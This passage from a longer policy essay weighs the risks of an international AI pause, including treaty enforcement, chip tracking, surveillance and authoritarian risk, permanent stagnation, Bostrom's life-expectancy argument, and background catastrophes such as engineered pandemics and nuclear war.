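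Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, power consumption and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centres to check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might carry out some of these checks and reduce the need for inspections.

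The treaty would also ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. It would still allow narrower applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview those researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on forbidden projects. Developers with permission for medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of illegal research.

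Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country or group was building superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. In a passage that Belrose quotes, Yudkowsky says more bluntly that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

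Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. These precedents make the treaty's powers less new, but the example of surveillance is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks it already goes too far.

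Their main reply is that unrestricted development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They could well be right about the odds, but under leximin the odds of an outcome don't matter once it is credible enough to be on the list.

### Tracking chips instead of people

The hardware behind AI is unusually easy to find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, and describes two ways to use it, controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design. The chip industry is also highly concentrated, with a single Dutch company supplying the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. This concentration could help a small group seize power, but it would also help governments enforce a pause without watching the public.

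The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It combines two temporary halts with a long, controlled slowdown. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the scenario begins with a pause on all new training while companies declare their chips, starting with those that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

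About 1% of sales can't be traced at first. Analysts find half of those chips with the help of satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to people who hand in the rest. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who helped with the scenario, puts the share of existing chips that governments could locate slightly lower, at 98.5%. He thinks a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

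The two countries don't have to trust each other, because each builds its new data centres where the other could seize them. Each would destroy its own chips rather than let them be seized, so a country that broke the agreement would lose much of its computing power. The threat is aimed at governments and machines, and it works without anyone searching private homes.

Alexander compares the rules for chips with American rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies have to register, keep the drugs secure and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. He estimates that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. The comparison works for a few factories and large customers, but less well for a product that anyone might eventually make at home.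 The American effort to stop people from making and selling illegal drugs has involved armed raids and mass imprisonment, and Alexander himself mentions no-knock raids and street searches as harms of banning cocaine.

### Where the rules could still spread

The *AI 2040* plan would not restrict phones and laptops at first. Alexander reports an estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. But if consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present total, governments might have to cap and tax it or require chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

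Hanson's prediction therefore comes partly true under the plan, in a mild form. Buyers might pay a tax or get a different chip, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop. The plan also depends on slowing the search for better algorithms. If algorithms kept getting six times more efficient each year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5–10% to 0.02–0.05% after three years, and criminals might be able to assemble that many by infecting computers with malware.

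Existing controls on advanced chips are already expanding, though commercial pressure can push them back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in the US Congress in restricting remote access to these chips through cloud services, which would extend the rules to renting chips as well as buying them. It also notes that the US government had just reopened a route for selling one of Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

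A more serious objection is that governments could read what people say to AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) notes that the plan would give them physical access to nearly all the computers that run AI, with optical taps that could read the traffic as plain text. By 2040, people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, so a government could learn almost everything by reading what they asked it. The plan promises consumers some systems that keep no record of their questions. But according to the critique, it limits computing power to 100,000 H100-equivalents with that guarantee, 100 million with a partial guarantee and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, only about a thousandth of the computing power would offer even partial privacy.

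One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with much more private use, and that governments would find surveillance even easier in a world with fewer AI companies and less public oversight. Another commenter doubted that China would ever accept the privacy rules, since the governments that carry out a plan can agree among themselves to drop the parts that limit their own power. This objection is strong because the privacy rules don't stop a rival from cheating, so neither government would need to enforce them against the other.

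Alexander answers that much of this surveillance already exists. For example, OpenAI staff discussed whether to report a user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. But a company that reviews some alarming conversations sees far less than a government that can read nearly all of them. The danger is greater under *AI 2040* than under a halt at AI's present level, because *AI 2040* allows AI to reach the level of top human experts and spread through the economy, which would leave people more dependent on it.

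### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Manheim compared the fear of a global dictatorship with objections to controls on nuclear weapons. He argued that those controls mostly contained the weapons and that the world still has no government like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. The agency has no army and no power over ordinary citizens.

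Chips resemble nuclear material in that both are expensive, both come from a few large facilities, and inspectors can count both. But the amount of material in a bomb depends on physics and has changed little. The International Atomic Energy Agency's planning figure is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If that amount fell sixfold every year, 8 kilograms would become 37 grams after three years and about one gram after five, and the present inspections would soon be useless.

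Nuclear controls have also failed to stop some countries from building weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has survived these failures, but a single secret project to build superintelligence might cause the catastrophe a pause was meant to prevent. Governments that believed this would accept fewer failures and might use harsher methods to avoid them.

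A participant in the same discussion objected that the great powers kept their own arsenals and mostly denied them to weaker countries, and challenged Manheim to name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had banned. Manheim offered human cloning and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is a close match, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and cloning offers a country little military or economic advantage. Governments did phase out CFCs, a useful industrial product, without a police state, but the incentive to cheat on an AI pause would be much stronger.

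The history of arms control suggests that a pause is more likely to collapse than to turn into a tyranny. Alexander notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), a commenter defending *AI 2040* estimates a roughly 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or badly weaken by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach a dangerous level unnoticed.

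One of Barnett's critics similarly predicted that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than live under totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments ruled some of the most powerful countries of the last century. These examples show that people can lose their freedom without choosing to, but not that every major power would lose it at the same time to stop AI. Barnett counts a pause that collapses as a failure anyway, but the difference matters for leximin because a collapsed pause brings back the dangers of building, while one that succeeds through tyranny adds a new outcome to the list.

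### A few years or indefinitely

Most of the dispute depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose again that a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that a secret developer is willing to spend two years training one. The table shows when 16 H100s, or just one, would be enough. It ignores improvements in chips, which would make the dates earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 16 chips are enough | One chip is enough |
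|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | After 3 years | After 4.5 years |
| Threefold | After 5 years | After 7 years |
| 1.5-fold | After 13 years | After 20 years |

Governments could enforce a pause of two or three years by concentrating on data centres and chip factories, even if research continued at full speed. They would have little reason to inspect ordinary computers, and two powerful countries could do most of the enforcement. The pause could still involve abuses, such as harassment of researchers, but it is not obvious how it would lead to a worldwide police state unless it were extended.

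An extension of the pause is quite possible. Barnett argued that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, so a government that demanded proof might never lift the pause. Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force for as long as AI remained catastrophically dangerous. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *AI 2040* aims to end its pause sooner, but would also let it continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

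For a pause of five to twenty years, the controls on research matter most. If they reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, governments could leave ordinary computers unregulated for well over a decade. These controls would be easier to enforce at first because few people are qualified to do the research, but others can learn the skills, and research doesn't require a factory. AI may also weaken the controls. Scher and colleagues warn that if models can do much of the work of developing AI, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive measures. Companies already use AI for some of that work, so a pause that began late might need those measures from the start.

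The two sides largely agree about a pause lasting more than a few decades. Alexander writes that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train dangerous AI. He adds that stopping technical progress altogether "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy, which is close to Barnett's conclusion. For this reason, Alexander wants to use the time an agreement provides and then move on from the pause.

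Even then, a pause might not require a world government, because many national governments could pass similar laws and exchange information, as they do against money laundering. But a single country that refused could become a haven for developers, and the others would have to tolerate it, buy its cooperation or use force. The more dangerous they thought AI was, the less likely they would be to tolerate a haven.

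### The worst credible case

An indefinite pause could therefore plausibly lead to lasting authoritarian rule, though each step towards it is uncertain and the pause could fail at any of them. In the worst version, the major powers conquer countries that refuse to join, put monitoring software on every computer and imprison people who study forbidden subjects. They then use the same methods against political opponents, and no independent country remains to shelter dissidents or show that another way of life is possible.

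Stalin's and Mao's governments each caused millions of deaths, and a world government set up to pause AI could kill even more people. But if it really enforced a ban on advanced AI, it would still need people to grow its food, repair its machines and police its cities. It would therefore be much less able to kill most of humanity than a ruler with an AI workforce, and its soldiers could still refuse orders or join a revolt.

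That dependence makes the regime easier to overthrow than one backed by advanced AI, but an attempt could still fail. North Korea's government has survived since 1948 with human guards and informers, and a world government would face no foreign army. On a person-affecting view, this outcome is terrible but much better than the sealed cities or the purge, because most people stay alive. On an impersonal view, the loss depends mainly on how long the regime lasts and how much it holds back technology.

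The regime might also break its own ban, using the chips it controls worldwide to train an AI army and workforce. The purge by a human ruler would then belong on the list for pausing as well as the one for building.

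## Permanent stagnation after a pause

A pause could also last forever without a tyranny enforcing it. People might keep their elections, courts and private lives but still die of the same diseases as their great-grandparents.

### Delay, slowdown and stagnation

In a delay, governments lift the pause and people reach the same technologies later than they would have without it. In a long slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate, so a discovery that would have taken 200 years might take 400. In permanent stagnation, people never reach those technologies.

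On an impersonal view, a late start loses very little, because almost all of the future's value lies far ahead. Greenblatt, estimating what an AI would lose by sparing people, puts the loss from a year's delay at well under a billionth of the resources within reach. At a billionth a year, a thousand-year pause would lose a millionth. If it also cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the gain would be about 10,000 times the loss. Bostrom accepts that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they make existential catastrophe less likely. The loss from a slowdown is harder to estimate, but it is also small if people eventually reach the same place.

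A permanent halt could forfeit nearly all of the future's potential value, but how much is lost depends on whether other technologies stall along with AI. A civilisation without advanced AI probably can't reach technological maturity, but it might still cure ageing and settle other planets, which could be worth a great deal. The serious candidate for second-worst outcome is a permanent ban on AI that also stops progress in other technologies.

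### How a temporary pause could become permanent

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends partly on who imposes it. When a leading company slows down to take precautions, its pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

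A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. People often care much more about what happens today than about what happens later, so they can postpone the same decision repeatedly. Suppose a government scores the danger of lifting the ban at 10 and the benefits, which take a year to arrive, at 15, but gives half weight to anything a year or more away. Lifting the ban today scores 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, while lifting it next year scores 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. The government therefore plans to lift the ban next year, but when next year comes, it makes the same calculation and postpones again.

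Even people who are perfectly consistent over time could extend a ban indefinitely. If the decision always belongs to people who are neither old nor ill, they can accept a few more decades of delay, and by then others like them will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, except where a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. A worldwide pause might create such a body.

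Supporters of a ban may not want it to be permanent. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no time limit but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps once genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to manage it. Barnett's forecast of an indefinite ban also covers any ban that lasts more than ten years, so most of the bans it covers would be temporary.

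In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, and by 1982 patients were using insulin made by engineered bacteria. The halt ended quickly because the people who had asked for it wanted to do the experiments, and because they could test the dangers on a small scale in sealed laboratories. AI developers would be just as eager to resume, but would find it harder to safely test a system that might outwit its testers.

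Bans on cloning human babies have lasted better. Many countries adopted them after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a child since. But these bans are a poor guide to how long a ban on advanced AI would last, because very few people want a cloned child, while armies, companies and hospitals would all want advanced AI.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, since some countries gave up a useful technology largely out of fear. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors, then reversed that decision thirty years later. These cases show that a stigma can outlast the event that caused it. They are weaker evidence about a worldwide ban, because France and China kept building reactors and the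 countries that stopped could get electricity in other ways.

None of these restrictions is much more than fifty years old. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign contact and technology for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853, and a worldwide ban would leave no outside power to force it open. A ban lasting several centuries is therefore credible, but a permanent one is much harder to believe in. If a ban had only a 1% chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. To last that long, it would have to become harder to lift over time, either because a regime had locked it in or because the world had lost the means to start again.

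### Whether progress would stop without AI

Scientists could still study everything else during a ban on AI. Their progress would depend on how hard new ideas are to find and how many people are looking for them.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity is falling sharply across many industries. Their best-known example is the density of computer chips, which has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research workforce has therefore had to grow by about 7% a year, a rate that no human population can sustain for long.

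AI might supply the additional researchers. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. A little over a year of such growth would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers to run at the same cost. AI is already useful for research, and the MIRI draft treaty would let people keep the models they have, so a pause starting now would stop this help from improving but would not remove it.

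Other economists dispute the diagnosis. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that US firms produce more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that patenting is about as strongly associated with higher productivity as it was four decades ago. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has weakened. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, though new products also made old ones obsolete faster. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests that adding vast numbers of AI researchers is the obvious remedy only if falling research productivity is the main constraint on growth. If the newer studies are right, a world without better AI would lose less. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can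 file more of them without inventing more.

The number of people looking for ideas may soon fall. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that global fertility is now probably below the replacement rate, the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady, and they see no economic force that would push it back up. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that, on their figures, world population would peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's central projection has it reaching about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, but the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* also put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, add that where women's lifetime births have fallen to a low level,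 they have not recovered.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what this would do to a world where growth comes from people having ideas. If the population shrinks at a steady rate for ever, income per person stops rising and settles at a fixed level. In one version of the model, that level is

y\* = y₀ × (1 + g / γη)^γ

Here y₀ is income today, g is its current growth rate, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and γ measures how much additional people raise income through their ideas. If g and η are both 1% and γ is one third, y\* is ∛4 times today's income, or about 60% more than now. Another plausible set of values gives about 90% more. Knowledge gets halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years.

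This is stagnation at a standard of living that most people today would envy, but hardly anyone would be left to enjoy it. If the population shrank by 1% a year, 8 billion people would become about 50 million after 500 years and about 350,000 after 1,000. If nothing interrupted the decline, it would end in extinction, which is already on the list of outcomes of pausing. Spears and Geruso warn in *With a Whimper* (2023) that well before then, a small population would be vulnerable to threats that a larger one could survive.

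If the population stopped shrinking, stagnation would not be permanent. In Jones's model, a constant population keeps producing new ideas, though more and more slowly. With settings like those above, income would be about three times today's after 1,000 years and nearly seven times after 10,000. Growth this slow might or might not lead to technological maturity. Jones also mentions that groups with many children, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, might end the population decline, because their share of the population grows with each generation.

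Past experience gives less reason for alarm. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, expects a small loss only after a long adjustment, and finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) describes research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on the years 1950 to 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020, possibly because a shortage of workers encourages labour-saving inventions. But a country with few children can use ideas from countries with many, which won't be possible if the whole world's population is shrinking. Many of the labour-saving inventions of the next few decades would also involve AI, so a strict pause would block part of the adjustment.

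General progress would therefore probably continue for a long time after AI was halted. General stagnation becomes plausible if the ban lasts for centuries while the population keeps falling. The ban and the population decline would each make it harder to recover from the other.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation

On a person-affecting view, the length of a pause stops mattering once everyone now alive has died, so a pause of 150 years is as bad as a permanent one. This is why Bostrom can answer Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

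The calculation starts from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, roughly the gap between average lifespan (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

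(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The break-even risk is sensitive to the assumptions. The first three rows below use Bostrom's basic formula. The fourth uses his formulas for discounting, which gives less weight to later years. In the last two, each extra year of life counts for less than the one before.

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Break-even risk of death |
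|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, mild risk aversion (0.26) | 93% |
| 1,400 years, strong risk aversion (0.9) | 30% |

Bostrom takes 0.26 from research in health economics. The 0.9 figure is invented to show how far a cautious person could lower the threshold.

The argument so far compares launching now with never launching. If safety research makes AI less dangerous, launching later can be better than either. On Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, the best plan is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk reaches 32%. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a ten-year pause.

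### Objections to the calculation

Ordinary deaths differ from extinction because people who die of old age usually leave behind children, friends and a society that carries on with what they cared about. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom concedes part of this. He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says he left the impersonal analysis for later work that might never get done.

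This objection holds even on a person-affecting view. Existing people have hopes for their future grandchildren, which extinction would defeat but a permanent ban would not. The few people who care only about their own remaining years can ignore the objection.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life, or how soon. Medicine might also lengthen lives without it, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to wait much longer. The calculation also counts every launch that doesn't kill everyone as a success, even if it leads to a takeover with survivors or rule by a few. If half of the non-fatal launches gave people no extra years, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, unless life in those futures was worse than death.

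Growiec and Prettner (2026) weigh the risks differently and reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They find that a planner with a realistic level of risk aversion may prefer to forgo transformative AI altogether if the risk can't be eliminated. The result reverses only if extra wealth can improve life without limit.

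Adding up years of life can also favour a launch that kills almost everyone. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, the other 240 million would live 336 billion more years in total, while 8 billion people under a permanent ban would live 320 billion. By the same reasoning, the purge that spares 400 million people would be better than stagnation. Almost nobody would accept that trade, least of all someone drawn to leximin by a concern for how badly things can go.

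Leximin doesn't depend on the 97%, because it doesn't use expected values. In Bostrom's model, the worst result of launching is that everyone dies immediately, and the only result of never launching is that people live another 40 years on average. Under maximin, the ban is therefore better, however long people would live after a successful launch.

### Whether a lost benefit can be a worst case

Lost benefits do count as harm under minimax regret, a decision rule developed by the statistician Leonard Savage. The chooser compares each option's result with the best one available in the same state of the world, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the invented scores below, the ban gets the same score whether or not AI would have been safe.

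| | AI would be safe | AI would kill everyone | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Permanent ban | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Minimax regret favors building, because a ban could forfeit 70 points and building only 30. Maximin favors the ban. Someone who says the worst thing about a ban is the good it would prevent is using minimax regret, perhaps without noticing. Leximin ranks each outcome by how good or bad it is in itself, so it doesn't lower a world's score a second time for a cure that nobody finds. The missed cure only means that the ban's list of possible outcomes lacks a better one at the top.

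Stagnation can still be bad in itself, because disease, ageing and poverty would continue, and these are bad whether or not AI could have ended them. On a person-affecting view, though, it ranks far above the sealed cities, the purge and a worldwide police state, because existing people would live out lives much like today's. Bostrom's argument makes stagnation look worse compared with a future of cured diseases, but is no reason to rank it below any of those three outcomes.

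On an impersonal view, permanent stagnation is a serious candidate for the second-worst outcome of pausing, but so is authoritarian enforcement. A tyranny that lasts as long as the ban is worse than stagnation alone, because it adds repression to the same lack of progress. But if the tyranny fell after 300 years and progress resumed, permanent stagnation in a free society would be the greater loss.

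## Disasters that advanced AI might have prevented

A pandemic or a nuclear war could devastate the world during a pause even if every country obeyed the ban on AI. Such a disaster counts against pausing if more advanced AI would have prevented it.

### State risks and transition risks

A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so the total risk grows with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives the example that if nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk comes from going through a change, and it doesn't generally grow if the change takes longer. Building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, while pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters are mainly state risks.

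If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% over ten years, 5% over fifty and 63% over a thousand. A pause of a few years adds little risk of this kind, but an indefinite pause could add a great deal.

Bostrom describes a 2021 model by D. Binder for choosing when to launch superintelligence if the goal is to maximise the chance of survival. The best time is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the chance of a safe launch is 80% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1% of its current value, to above 80.08%. On these figures, even slow safety research would justify a long pause.

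A transition can also create a state risk. Inventing nuclear weapons was a transition, but the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since. AI could have the same effect if it permanently made weapons easier to build.

Under leximin, these figures matter only for deciding whether a disaster passes the plausibility test. If the threshold is one chance in fifty, a disaster with a yearly risk of 0.1% would be too unlikely to list for a ten-year pause, but likely enough to list for a fifty-year one.

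### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The best-known older estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the tournament's 169 participants as 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. In the table, Ord's figures are the chances of an existential catastrophe within a century, which includes a collapse with no recovery. The tournament figures are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

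| Disaster | Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Over 10% of people die (tournament) | Extinction (tournament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.07% |
| Natural disasters, excluding disease | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.004% |

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, and Ord's broader definition can explain only part of that gap. The tournament's biology experts put the chance of extinction at 1%. Past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

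None of these columns gives the chance of a collapse that leaves survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse as a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain global civilisation. A disaster that killed 10% of people might fall well short of that. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, but most of Europe's kingdoms survived.

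More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If progress is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, the median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe and attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI.

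These figures leave about 5 percentage points for other causes in both cases. With rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10 points of it. With slow progress, if AI's 2% is roughly 30% of the total, then the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Subtracting medians is crude, and slow progress is not the same as a pause. Still, the case against pausing depends on rapid AI progress making other catastrophes much less likely, and the experts don't seem to expect that.

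In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could cause human extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission considered both unlikely. *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) identifies the nuclear danger as global famine and the AI danger as people using AI to develop biological weapons. An engineered pandemic may therefore involve AI. Some experts surveyed in 2026 similarly argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it.

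### Engineered pandemics

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

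The study also examined how much safeguards would help if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The safeguards were stronger protections on AI models and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The last two columns below assume that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
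| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| AI helps non-experts | 1.25% | 12% | 47% |
| AI helps non-experts, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |

Most epidemics started by a lone attacker with AI help would be far too small to cause a collapse. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing 12,000 more expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, fewer than COVID-19 caused. A collapse would require a much deadlier disease, which would more likely come from a state weapons programme or a well-funded group.

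It is hard to measure how much current models help an attacker. *AI and biological risk* reports that models gave novices meaningful help but stayed below the developers' thresholds for serious risk, and that those thresholds are unclear. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold at five times the score of people working without the model. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That model is from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the biology section of an international report on AI safety, says that AI's relationship with biological research shifted fundamentally in the past year.

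More advanced AI could also protect people, for example by spotting outbreaks earlier and designing vaccines and drugs. But design is often the quick part. Scientists designed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until eleven months later. Bostrom similarly argues that, across medicine, clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time even when a discovery comes quickly.

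The effect of a pause depends on when it starts. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of human level might spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons before stronger systems could provide a defence. A pause that began before that point could prevent some of the danger, but a later one would prolong the period when the world is most exposed, because people would still have the existing models. But governments could still require companies to screen DNA orders during a pause, and by the experts' estimates the two safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. That weakens the claim that only more advanced AI could prevent such a pandemic.

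### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would consist of the opposite forms. None exist, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people might one day make them, and that they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought the ability to create such organisms was at least ten years away.

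The forecasting tournament took place before this warning and had no separate question about mirror bacteria. The danger also differs from an ordinary state risk, because waiting brings it about only if somebody does the research. Making the first mirror cell would probably take years of specialised work, and scientists and funders could refuse to take part.

AI could shorten the work of creating mirror bacteria by helping to design the cell's parts. It could also speed up the search for drugs that kill them, but protecting crops and wild plants would be much harder than treating patients. A pause in AI development might therefore delay both the danger and the defence. A long pause that did not also restrict research on creating mirror bacteria would give people time to make them without AI's help.

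### Nuclear war

Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us* quotes an editorial from medical journals warning that a large war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million people or more in the near term. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests in a nuclear winter that kills another 5–6 billion, leaving 2–3 billion survivors, many in the southern hemisphere. The famine estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere and whether survivors share food and switch to hardier crops.

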